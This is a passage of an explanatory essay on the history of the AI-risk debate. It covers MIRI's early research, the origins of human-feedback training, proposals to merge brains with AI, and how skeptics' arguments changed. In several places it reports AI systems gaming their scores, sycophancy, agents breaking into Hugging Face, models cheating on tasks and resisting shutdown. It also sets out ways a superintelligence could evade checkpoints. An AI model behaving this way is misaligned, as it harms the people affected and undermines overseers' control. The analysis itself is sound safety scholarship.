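- **Self-improvement.** People can use a new skill for longer if they learn it early.
- **Growth.** An hour spent recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of work later.
- **Serial depth.** Some research has stages that people must finish in order, like the floors of a skyscraper.

Ord guessed that specific research in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. If both figures are relative to an hour of later research, they differ by a factor of a hundred. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether the risk was real, give the subject academic credibility or help attract people and money.

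Ord's advice depended on having time. He used survey dates that put most of the risk 25 to 35 years away. If a field grows by 20% a year, adding one researcher now leads to about 237 after 30 years, but only about 6 after 10. A real field would probably stop growing so fast well before 30 years. A nearer deadline makes recruiting less valuable and specific research more valuable, because researchers can see the problem more clearly. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody should be sure when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty should affect how people divide the work.

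### What the two sides said in 2013

Karnofsky called the meeting on October 27, 2013, because he, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science, often told one another that MIRI's strategy was bad. He admitted that he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser spoke for MIRI. MIRI (2014) published a summary of the disagreements after all five participants had approved it. Events have since tested several of those disagreements.

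| Question | Yudkowsky | His critics | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people build an AI that simply answers questions? | It is really hard | It is relatively plausible | Chatbots were in wide use within ten years |
| Can people examine what such a system is doing inside? | Often not at first, and only partly later | It should not be too hard | Researchers still understand neural networks only partly |
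| Could an AI learn to produce smiles instead of happiness? | Yes, and this kind of failure is worrying | It seems implausible | Models often exploit their scores, though not on that scale |
| Will logical or statistical methods work? | Safety needs lawful reasoning and a goal people can inspect | Logical methods are unlikely to reach human level | Statistical methods produced today's leading systems |
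| Will people rally behind safety? | It is hard to get them to | It is relatively easy | Leading companies and universities formed safety teams |

Yudkowsky also said that neural networks had "lost", but Steinhardt replied that they were "the hottest thing around". Steinhardt admitted that he knew of nobody working on how to give a machine the right rule for learning its goals, and Yudkowsky expected this would still be true in 30 years. Within four years, researchers at leading companies were publishing work on how machines could learn what people want.

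Karnofsky preferred to leave the hard philosophical problems until researchers had a laboratory where "you're able to poke your AI", and he expected AI tools to help solve them. Yudkowsky worried that people might not have enough time left by then. Most safety research now takes place in roughly the conditions Karnofsky described, though companies continue to build more powerful systems while researchers study the current ones.

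### What the early research produced

MIRI's best-known technical work was on formal self-reference. One problem involved a machine that acts only when it can prove an action is safe, and that tries to build a better successor that follows the same rule.

1. To approve the successor, the machine has to know that whatever the successor proves is true.
2. If both use the same rules of proof, the machine has to prove that its own rules never lead to a false conclusion.
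3. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that no consistent set of rules that can prove the basic facts of arithmetic can do this.
4. The machine can therefore fully trust only a successor with weaker rules. That successor would have the same problem, so each generation would be able to prove less than the last.

By the time of the meeting, Paul Christiano was working on a way around this that used probabilities instead of proof. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that no one has yet proved or refuted. These are real mathematical results, but they had little to do with how companies came to build AI. A language model produces each word without any proof that it is safe, and developers judge a new model mainly by testing it.

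MIRI also worked on decision theory, studying how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice or when copies of it face the same choice. Suppose two copies of a program each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a program that defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the other copy does, so the usual argument is that each should defect. MIRI's researchers argued that identical copies will choose alike, so each should cooperate and get 3 instead of 1. Philosophers still debate these decision theories. Companies now run many copies of the same model, which makes the problem more realistic, but the theories have had no evident role in how companies train those models.

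Other researchers hoped to keep a powerful AI safe by limiting it to answering questions. At the meeting, Amodei suggested that such a system should store as little as possible between questions, to give it less opportunity to manipulate anyone. Yudkowsky replied that whatever caused the manipulation the first time would cause it again after the reset. Early chatbots mostly started each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, and his point applies to sycophancy, which persists after a reset because it comes from training. Companies then gave their systems memory and the ability to act. Tightly limited systems remain mainly in Bengio's Scientist AI proposal and in the closed environments that developers use for tests.

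Research on agents that accept shutdown defined the problem clearly but did not fully solve it. The most Soares and colleagues could do was make an agent indifferent to its off switch, and developers did not go on to use their mathematics. But the problem is still relevant, because developers train models to accept correction and researchers test whether models resist being shut down.

Learning values from behavior came closest to later practice. Steinhardt described programs that infer what a driver wants from how they drive. If the driver takes a smooth road for 12 minutes when a bumpy one would take 10, avoiding the bumps must be worth at least 2 minutes to them. Ng had helped found this line of research, and in 2000, fifteen years before the Mars remark, he and Russell published methods for inferring an agent's goals from its behavior. Yudkowsky objected that people had already sorted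 the roads into types for the program, whereas an AGI would have to form concepts like "slippery" by itself. Neural networks later learned such concepts from data, but language models mostly learn from examples and ratings, without first inferring the goal behind a person's behavior.

### Where training from human feedback came from

The idea of teaching a machine by reward goes back at least to Turing's "child machine". By 2009, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas had let people train a program to play Tetris by signaling approval or disapproval. Other researchers working on robots and games soon developed methods that learned from comparisons, since people find it easier to pick the better of two attempts than to score each one.

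The version that led to today's chatbots came from Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind in June 2017. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one. A neural network then learned to give each clip a score *r* that would explain the choices:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the prediction is that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. If they prefer it more often than that, training widens the gap between the scores. A second program learns by reinforcement to earn high scores. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. OpenAI later applied the method to language models and used it to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

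The technique therefore came mostly from ordinary machine learning, as the skeptics would have expected. But the people who developed this version wanted to make AI safer, and two of them had taken part in the early debate. At the 2013 meeting, Amodei suggested an AI that explains its plans and keeps learning people's values from their feedback. Yudkowsky responded to ideas like this with "You're doomed, it will manipulate you". He underestimated how useful the method would be, though sycophancy is a mild form of the problem he expected.

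### What MIRI said about its own work

Yudkowsky said in 2013 that he had never had much hope of handing results to a careless AGI project decades later. He wanted to gather people who could work on safety from the start, whether at MIRI or elsewhere. In 2015 Nate Soares (So8res), who was taking over as MIRI's director, wrote that the old Singularity Institute had made "some obvious mistakes", and he planned to work more with mainstream academics.

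In December 2020, MIRI reported limited progress on the research that had most excited its leaders, and said it was looking for more promising paths. This research had begun in 2017, so the report was not a direct judgment of the earlier work in logic and decision theory. In 2024, MIRI moved its main effort to policy and public communication. A reader commenting on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) welcomed the change and agreed that researchers were very unlikely to solve the technical problem fast enough and that the alternative was to slow AI down.

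The disappointing results support the skeptics' prediction that early techniques wouldn't fit later machines. But MIRI changed course because it thought too little time remained, which is hard to reconcile with the objection that it had started too early.

### Was waiting good advice?

The objection was a good forecast about specific techniques. Goertzel was right that researchers would learn a lot from early systems, and Wang was right that training would shape a system's behavior more than a carefully written goal would. Neither point shows that safety research should have waited, because early work can produce more than techniques.

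Some early concepts have lasted. At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky explained why a machine's values might go wrong even as its knowledge improved. A false belief leads to failed predictions, so "reality bites back", but a wrong goal need not cause any prediction to fail. He also argued that 10,000 successful tests are a poor guide to a situation unlike any of them, which remains a central problem in alignment training. In 2011 Tallinn wanted researchers to develop "tripwires", mechanisms that would automatically shut down an AGI if it behaved unexpectedly. OpenAI and Anthropic now use monitors that can stop a model, although the idea could have come from ordinary computer security.

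The later work of people from the early debate is stronger evidence. In 2016 Amodei, Steinhardt, Christiano and three colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described problems such as reward hacking in terms that machine learning researchers could test. Amodei and Steinhardt had told MIRI that academics could do this kind of work. *Practically-A-Book Review* describes how AI safety grew from the hobby of a few people in the early 2000s into a medium-sized field, with teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and several universities. This is roughly what Ord had hoped early work would achieve.

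The field might have grown without its early advocates. Selman thought AI researchers became more concerned mainly because machines had begun to see and hear. Engineers would also have noticed reward hacking even if nobody had written about paperclip maximizers. Early advocates probably brought the work forward by some years, but nobody can say how many.

Early concern may also have made the danger worse. It helped inspire OpenAI and Anthropic, which now race each other, and safety research on training from human feedback made chatbots much more useful and helped start the commercial boom. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, warned Tallinn in 2011 that "the actions we associate with defusing the bomb" might be the ones most likely to set it off. If safety-minded founders sped up dangerous AI more than they sped up safety research, the early effort did more harm than good. But without them, someone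 else might have started the same race a little later, with fewer people ready to work on safety.

On balance, waiting to start safety research still looks like poor advice. The early effort was small, so it took few people from other work, and some of them were ready once there were systems to study. The harm came mainly from building powerful AI sooner, which most of the skeptics who advised waiting never opposed. Goertzel's own plan required people to study early systems and then decide together whether to continue, pause or build something to watch over AI. Researchers are now studying those systems, but companies are training the next ones without waiting for that decision.

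## Would people merge with AI instead of being overtaken?

Some writers expected brain implants and other links to computers to improve people at the same rate as AI, so that there would be no separate party to fear. The race to build more powerful AI would then be less dangerous. This is an objection to step 5 of the argument for concern, because people with the same powers as an AI could defend their own interests.

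In 2001, the physicist Stephen Hawking recommended connecting human brains directly to computers because he saw a real danger that computers would take over. According to *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, he thought people urgently needed these connections "so that computers can add to human intelligence".

### Kurzweil's timetable

Ray Kurzweil gave the fullest version of the idea that people would merge with AI in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He expected nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells, to enter the brain through the bloodstream and communicate wirelessly with its neurons. They would add fast connections to the brain's hundred trillion slow ones and link people directly to AI.

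| Date | What Kurzweil expected |
|---|---|
| Around 2030 | Nanobots expand people's memory and thinking |
| End of the 2030s | The nonbiological part of people's thinking begins to predominate |
| 2045 | The nonbiological intelligence created that year is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005 |

He wrote that an AI embedded in people's bodies and brains would reflect their values "because it will be us". He admitted that nothing could give absolute protection against an AI at least as intelligent as humans.

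Others who discussed merging had less faith in it. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Hans Moravec thought people could keep up by moving their minds into computers. But he expected AGI to come first, and thought the transferred minds would be weaker than AIs unless they became radically nonhuman. Kevin Warwick, an engineer who has experimented with implants in his own arm, thought implants could enhance people but might also give them "cyborg values" unlike ordinary human ones. Hugo de Garis saw no point in merging, because the computer would have so much more processing power that the biological part would hardly matter.

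Kurzweil had conceded much of this before he wrote the book. In *Response to Stephen Hawking* (Kurzweil, 2001), he agreed that people should connect their brains to computers, but expected this to let them keep pace with AI for only a couple of extra decades, until about mid-century. After that, he expected the hybrid brain to be almost entirely nonbiological. He still expected this in 2005 but didn't regard it as a defeat, because he counted any intelligence that came from human civilization as human.

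Sotala and Yampolskiy listed merging with AI among the most promising medium-term responses to AGI risk, alongside regulation and confining AGIs to closed environments. They favored merging through brain emulation, because anyone still partly biological would be held back by the speed of their biological part. They thought emulation might help people control unsafe AIs until someone developed safe ones, but they expected AGIs to eventually outperform even emulated people in every field.

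### Bostrom's objections

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that brain implants were unlikely to produce superintelligence. Brain surgery can cause infection, bleeding and other harm, so a healthy person needs a very good reason to have it. Most of the benefits are also available without surgery, since people can use a computer with their eyes and fingers. Even if surgery were perfectly safe, people already have systems for getting information into and out of the brain, and a faster connection wouldn't make the brain itself think faster, as the reading-group guide *SRG 4* notes in summarizing his argument.

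These systems are very unequal. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. An essay by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, discussed by the brain-implant company Paradromics, puts human behavior in general at 10 to 50 bits a second.

| Channel | Bits per second |
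|---|---|
| Human behavior, such as typing | 10 to 50 |
| A slow internet connection | 1 million |
| One eye to the brain (Bostrom's figure) | Nearly 10 million |
| All the senses together | Billions |

Even the slow internet connection is at least 20,000 times faster than a person's output. But the senses already take in far more than anyone can act on. Paradromics accepts that, on these figures, extra sensory input is unlikely to speed up thought.

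Faster output would help more, but only with part of the work. If a report takes 50 minutes to think through and 10 minutes to type, an implant that made typing instantaneous would save 10 minutes. An AI that also did the thinking could save most of the hour, and people could use it without an implant.

*Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, by mdserruya, makes the same point about animals. It argues that "a bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo" because brain organization separates humans from other apes.

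This is a strong objection to a device that only connects a brain to a computer. It is weaker against Kurzweil's nanobots, which were supposed to enlarge the part of the system that thinks, though nobody has built anything like them.

### Brain implants in 2026

The best-known implant company is Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. Its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, had been paralyzed from the neck down since an accident that year. In January 2024 a surgeon removed a small piece of his skull, and a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, an area of the brain that controls movement. Vance writes in *The Merge* that Arbaugh had used a stick in his mouth to operate a screen, and that the implant was meant to let him move a cursor, send messages and play chess by thinking about where the cursor should go.

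Seven people received Neuralink's implant at a London hospital between October and December 2025, according to UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that the company's trials had 21 participants in January 2026. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that by November the total had passed 30 and the US Food and Drug Administration had approved a later-stage trial called LINK. The implant is still experimental, but LINK is a pivotal trial, the kind a company uses to seek permission to sell a device.

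BCI Intel's *bci implant count* estimates that about 100 people across all research programs had received brain implants for movement or communication by March 2026. More than 200,000 people have deep brain stimulators, which send electrical pulses into the brain to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. These stimulators show that brain surgery can become fairly common for patients with serious illnesses, but they don't connect anyone to an AI.

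Some implants turn brain activity into words. Longterm Wiki's *Brain-Computer Interfaces* gives a rate of about 50 to 62 words a minute, less than half the speed of ordinary conversation. The technology has been improving, and Moran (2026), in *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials*, describes people using it at home at speeds approaching natural conversation. That is a large gain for someone who can't speak, but it would be no gain for a healthy person, who can already talk at that speed.

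No trial has shown that an implant raises a healthy person's mental ability. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists active studies for people with paralysis or severe speech impairment and a planned one for people with severe vision impairment. All three are meant to give patients an ability they have lost or never had.

Bostrom's worry about surgery has also held up. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviews reports of neurological and wound complications and finds that the studies are small, sometimes include the same patients, and often follow patients too briefly. Tu warns against treating any current design as generally safe. A paralyzed person might reasonably accept that uncertainty, but a healthy person who can already use a keyboard has much less to gain.

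Musk has said Neuralink will move to "high-volume" production. Carolina Aguilar, who runs a competing company, takes this to mean hundreds of implants a year, rising toward the low thousands and perhaps eventually tens of thousands (The Debrief's *Neuralink reaches 21 patients as Elon Musk continues push*). At 10,000 a year, Neuralink would take a century to reach a million people.

AI has moved much faster. Between Arbaugh's operation and the approval of LINK, it went from chatbots to agents that can do a large share of paid freelance projects. Yudkowsky had suggested a possible reason, in a comparison that Sotala and Yampolskiy repeat. It is easier to work out the principles of flight and build a Boeing 747 than to make a living bird large enough to carry passengers and keep it healthy. AI companies can also test many versions of a model and discard the failures, which surgeons can't do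 with patients.

In his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI*, Kurzweil still puts the singularity in 2045 and expects nanobots to connect people's brains to computers during the 2030s. It is too early to call these dates wrong. But his forecast requires a safe device that works throughout the brain without surgery, and today's implants record from small areas and require an operation.

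The idea also still attracts founders. Musk sees Neuralink as a step toward merging people with machines, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has co-founded a brain-interface company called Merge Labs. Trent McConaghy, a guest on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 222*), wants to speed up brain interfaces so that people can compete with superintelligence. He and others in his "bci/acc" movement see the danger from AI as a reason to hurry, whereas earlier skeptics expected merging to happen anyway and remove the danger.

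### Does using AI count as merging?

The forecast looks more accurate if merging with AI doesn't require a brain implant. More than a billion people use AI, and many write, program or make decisions with its help. The bci/acc slides *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces* compare brain interfaces to bicycles and keyboards, which become part of the user. By that standard, using a chatbot could also count as merging with AI.

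Some early skeptics expected something like this. Blay Whitby thought computers would augment people rather than replace them. Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems, doubted that a single computer would ever become superintelligent. He expected superintelligence to come from a "global brain", the combined intelligence of everyone on Earth, as technology connected people more closely.

They were right that a great many people would gain abilities from AI. Someone who has never learned to program can now get working software by describing it. But these people don't control the AI they use. The company that runs a model decides how to train it and can alter or withdraw it at any time. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable for 19 days in June 2026 because of a dispute they had no part in. People who download a model can keep it, but they still can't inspect its goals.

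Control can also shrink while ability grows. Suppose a manager makes 20 decisions a day with advice from an AI and checks every one. Later, AI agents make 2,000 decisions a day, and the manager still has time to check 20. The manager gets a hundred times as much done but checks only 1% of it. This is a great improvement if the agents share the manager's aims, but if they don't, the manager may not find out until after they have caused harm.

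Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly replied to Heylighen that AIs might come to make up most of the global brain, which could then do things its human members didn't agree with. This is close to their slower route to catastrophe, in which society hands over one decision after another to AI. Widespread use of AI would also be the first stage of that process, so it is poor evidence that people won't be overtaken.

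### Would merging protect people?

Even if Kurzweil's nanobots worked as he hoped, a hybrid whose biological brain still did most of the thinking would be slower than an AI with no brain attached. If the machine did most of the thinking instead, the outcome would depend on whether it shared the person's goals, which is the original alignment problem.

Supporters of merging tend to answer that the machine would be part of the person. The bci/acc slides describe the silicon part growing until it far outweighs the biological part, and add, "Remember, it's all still you!" They predict that the market and the risk from AI will push people toward giving up their biological part entirely. But calling the result "you" doesn't show that it would care about the same things as the original person. Kurzweil's claim that AI would still be human has the same weakness.

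Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a more promising version of merging, in which an artificial extension works on the same principles as the brain and joins it gradually. Such an extension might leave a person's values roughly intact, while a program very unlike a brain might change how the original brain worked. Today's language models learn from human writing, but nobody has shown that they work enough like a brain to be a safe extension of one.

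Connecting brains to AI could also create new dangers. McConaghy points out that brain interfaces may eventually write to the brain as well as read from it. A company, a government or an AI with bad goals could then influence a person far more directly than a chatbot can. Kurzweil saw part of this problem. He warned that malicious software would become much more dangerous once people had software running in their brains, and he thought governments would sometimes have a legitimate need to monitor that software.

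Merging also wouldn't stop people from building separate AIs. These would usually be cheaper, since they need no surgery and a company can copy them, so competition would favor them even if some people preferred to merge. Anyone who couldn't afford to merge, or didn't want to, would face both the separate AIs and the enhanced people.

Human enhancement could have helped more modestly, by making people better at solving the problem before powerful AI arrived, but AI is now far ahead of enhancement. Sotala and Yampolskiy also noted that cleverer people would find it easier to develop dangerous technologies.

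Merging with AI therefore fails as a safeguard, and the expectation that it would come first was also wrong. Kurzweil may still be right that people will connect their brains to AI by 2045. But the connection would protect them only if someone had already learned how to make an AI that reliably shares human goals, and such an AI would be safe without being connected to anyone's brain.

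## How have the critics changed their arguments?

Most of the objections covered so far date from before 2015. Since then, a few well-known skeptics have changed their minds, while others have kept their conclusion and found new reasons for it. New critics have also joined the debate, and many of them care mainly about the harm AI does today.

### Three lists of objections

Three surveys give a rough picture of the change. The 2014 survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy collected reasons for doing nothing about AGI. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism – A Comprehensive Survey*, sorted a much larger set of skeptical remarks by the mistake they thought each contained. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, took three arguments from news stories, blogs and interviews, wrote each out as premises and a conclusion, and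 tested it.

| Objection | 2014 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to matter | Yes | Yes | No |
| Superintelligence is impossible | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI would have no reason to harm people | Yes | Yes | No |
| Other problems deserve the attention | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The danger is people, not AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| People would have many chances to step in | In part | Yes | Yes |

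The argument marked "in part" is that AGI will take a long time to develop, which leaves plenty of time to deal with it.

The objections missing from the 2025 list are still in use. Swoboda and colleagues chose the three arguments they thought most popular and said there were others. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that 42% of AI experts agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, came close to the old argument that intelligence brings goodness when she said in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

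Critics also still complain that the worry comes from science fiction. The 2009 AAAI panel was skeptical of "radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors", in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) calls it a scandal that a 1990s dream of superintelligence is still shaping debate. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) goes further and denies that "artificial intelligence" names any coherent set of technologies. Bender may be right that the label is too broad, but people can still ask whether a particular system is dangerous.

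The claim that human extinction would not matter has become harder to find. Yampolskiy's 2021 list included it as "Let the Smarter Beings Win", and a few technologists still defend it, but it isn't one of the three popular arguments from 2025.

All three lists come from people who take AI risk seriously. Yampolskiy co-wrote two of them, and Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue. A skeptic might have chosen different arguments or stated them better.

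### Does worrying about the future distract from present harms?

Nordmann and Dennett had already complained that speculation about superintelligence took attention from nearer problems. In newer versions of this argument, the neglected problems usually come from AI itself, and include biased decisions, surveillance, false information and lost jobs. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said in November 2025 that "AI is already killing us today" through harms such as unemployment and surveillance, according to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025).

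Some of these critics also argue that talk of extinction attracts investment by making AI sound powerful, and that it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions. Few people could have made this argument in 2014, when no large company had built its business on the idea of AGI.

Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for the charge. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment. Executives in other industries also have a lot of influence over policy, and they usually play risks down. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. So a politician can attend to present harms while people are arguing about future ones, though we don't know what Newsom would have done without that argument.

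The best direct test of the distraction argument is a set of experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Some participants saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. If the argument were right, people who read about extinction should have worried less about harms such as bias and misinformation.

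Two experiments asked people to rate AI's ability to cause a catastrophe on a five-point scale, and the extinction headlines raised that rating by about a quarter of a point. The headlines had no consistent effect on worry about present harms. In one experiment, participants who saw them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The effect disappeared in a later, larger experiment. Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

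These results count against the idea that ordinary readers can worry about only one thing at a time. But as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. A foundation might move $2 million of its AI research budget from studying biased software to studying extinction. Or, if alarming news brought in another $5 million, it could spend more on both. An experiment with headlines can't show which happens more often.

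The argument also depends on separating present harms from speculative ones, which has become harder. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complained that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the debate that September. But Sinha names the break-in at Hugging Face as one of the triggers, and it was a present harm as well as a reason to worry about later systems.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* makes a different case for calling the future risk speculative. It argues that 60 years have passed without recursive self-improvement or strategic misalignment, so people should lower their estimate of the danger. How far they should lower it depends on whether the signs ought to have appeared by now. Suppose someone starts with a 10% chance that advanced AI will be catastrophic:

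| If the danger were real, the chance of seeing signs by 2025 | Estimate after seeing none |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

The second row is closer to the truth, because for most of those 60 years computers couldn't hold a conversation, let alone plan a takeover. The 2026 break-ins also add a little to a nearly empty record.

### Is human misuse the real danger?

Another group of critics accepts that AI could do enormous damage but expects people to cause it. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. In outline:

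1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with human failings, such as malice, recklessness or poor judgment.
2. People can therefore reduce the risk by reducing those failings.
3. They already have other good reasons to do that.
4. So there is little need for separate work on AI that escapes human control.

The first step is unclear about what "failing" means. If it means malice or obvious carelessness, the step is probably false, because several research groups could each act sensibly and somebody could still make something dangerous by combining their work. If it includes every decision that turns out badly, the step is true of all technology and gives no guidance.

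The conclusion also doesn't follow. Anyone who wants to prevent reckless decisions about AI has to know which decisions are reckless, and that requires studying how a system might escape control. At Hugging Face, no malicious user told the agents to break in. Screening customers would not have prevented the break-in, but better training or a more secure test environment might have.

Still, the argument is a useful correction. Even an AI without superintelligence or strange goals can help people who already want to do harm. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers got a drug-discovery AI to propose thousands of potential chemical weapons. In 2016, Eric Schmidt expected people to notice a dangerous AI and turn it off. In 2023, he said that AI posed an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use.

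As Schmidt's change suggests, skeptics who say that the real danger is misuse have accepted that AI poses a major risk, which a skeptic could still deny in 2014. Yampolskiy considers deliberate misuse the strongest argument against the skeptics, because someone could build a dangerous AI on purpose even if a particular story about accidental disaster is flawed.

### Would people have many chances to step in?

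The argument from checkpoints extends the old reply that people could simply switch a dangerous machine off. Its supporters say a superintelligence couldn't threaten humanity until people had made a series of choices, any of which they could make differently. Steven Pinker gave a short version in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), where he imagined an all-powerful, tamperproof "Doomsday Computer" and advised, "don't build one."

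Blake Richards and three colleagues gave a fuller version in the magazine *Noema* in 2023. They argued that a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive because it would depend on them for electricity, chips and data centers, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. In their view, it could do without people only if the economy were fully automated, and people would notice if they were building such an economy. They added that people could also refuse to give it control of weapons.

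Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint after the arrival of superintelligence would work, because such a system could earn money in financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into weapons systems and copy itself to other computers. Their answer depends heavily on how superintelligence is defined. A system that greatly exceeds people at planning would still need somebody to run the chip factories, at least for a while, and Richards and colleagues are right that this dependence takes time to remove. But the dependence protects people only while it lasts, and companies are working to automate as much of the economy as they can.

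The checkpoints before superintelligence are more promising. To use them, people have to recognize that a model is dangerous and agree not to build it. Swoboda and colleagues were pessimistic about both, partly because no leading company had joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. The record has improved somewhat since then. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026, but the pauses were short and limited, and rivals kept working.

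People may also fail to intervene when they have the chance. Competition, or a shared belief that a system is safe, could lead them past several checkpoints in a row. The checkpoint argument therefore supports creating places where people will stop and look, such as required tests before a release, but it is a poor reason to relax, because checkpoints help only if someone is worried enough to use them.

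### Who changed their mind?

Holden Karnofsky, who had made the case for tool AI in 2012, explained his change of mind in a 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organization he led. He wrote that he had mainly wondered why so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried. He had guessed that the experts had strong reasons they weren't bothering to explain, and the difference between tools and agents seemed to be one of them.

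As Karnofsky got to know AI researchers better and watched the reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he decided that no academic field specialized in AI risk. That made the experts' silence much weaker evidence that the problem was unimportant, and he openly withdrew the inference he had drawn from it. In the post explaining this change, he didn't say that his description of tool AI had been wrong. He became an advocate of work on AI risk, although he wrote that he wasn't certain he had been right to change his mind, and he later joined Anthropic.

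Douglas Hofstadter and Yoshua Bengio both changed their minds about timing. In 2008 Hofstadter thought the singularity was probably centuries away, but in a 2023 interview he said that progress in neural networks had shaken some of his deepest beliefs and that AI might soon eclipse people. Bengio had thought human-level AI could take decades or even centuries, but in 2023 he estimated 5 to 20 years. A year later he and his co-authors wrote that there was a responsible path "if we have the wisdom to take it". He has since been developing Scientist AI.

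Other prominent skeptics changed their arguments without changing their conclusion:

| Skeptic | Earlier argument | Later argument |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Ng | Work on the problem is premature (2015) | Large companies encourage fear of extinction because strict rules would hurt open-source rivals (2023) |
| Yann LeCun | AI won't try to preserve itself unless people build that in (mid-2010s) | The chance of catastrophe is below 1% (2023) |
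| Steven Pinker | A clever machine need not want power (2015) | Competent engineers wouldn't give an untested AI control of the world (2018) |
| Oren Etzioni | Most experts think superintelligence is more than 25 years away (2016) | Warning signs will appear before the danger does (2020) |

A critic could make any of these later arguments without giving up the earlier one. Ng, for example, could believe both that the work was premature and that companies were exploiting the fear. When a critic stops repeating an argument, outsiders usually can't tell whether the critic has abandoned it or found another that suits the moment better.

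Pinker's later argument is the easiest to compare with events. In a passage that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, he mocked the idea that people could be gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI "yet so moronic" that they gave it control without testing it. He also thought it absurd that such an AI could wreak havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". Nobody has given an AI control of the world, but companies have connected agents to the live internet before they knew how the agents would behave, sometimes as part of the tests themselves. Models also sometimes cheat on tasks without misunderstanding them.

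Etzioni, whom Yampolskiy describes as an early leader in AI safety, compared his warning signs to canaries in a coal mine. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that waiting for the canaries to collapse is like buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already burning. Both points can be right, since warning signs are valuable but people need to decide beforehand how they will respond to them.

### What divides the worried from the unworried?

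Field's survey is a more systematic way to find out what skeptical experts think. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
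|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
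| Technical researchers should be concerned about them | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Respondents who expected AI to remain a tool were more likely to think that people could switch it off and that the risks were overstated, and they wanted AGI sooner. Those who expected AI to have drives toward self-preservation were more likely to think that researchers should be concerned. These experts were therefore divided mainly over an old question, whether AI is a tool that people control or an agent that might resist them.

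Field suspects that much of the skepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Among those who knew the idea well, 29% expected AI to remain a tool, compared with 41% of the rest.

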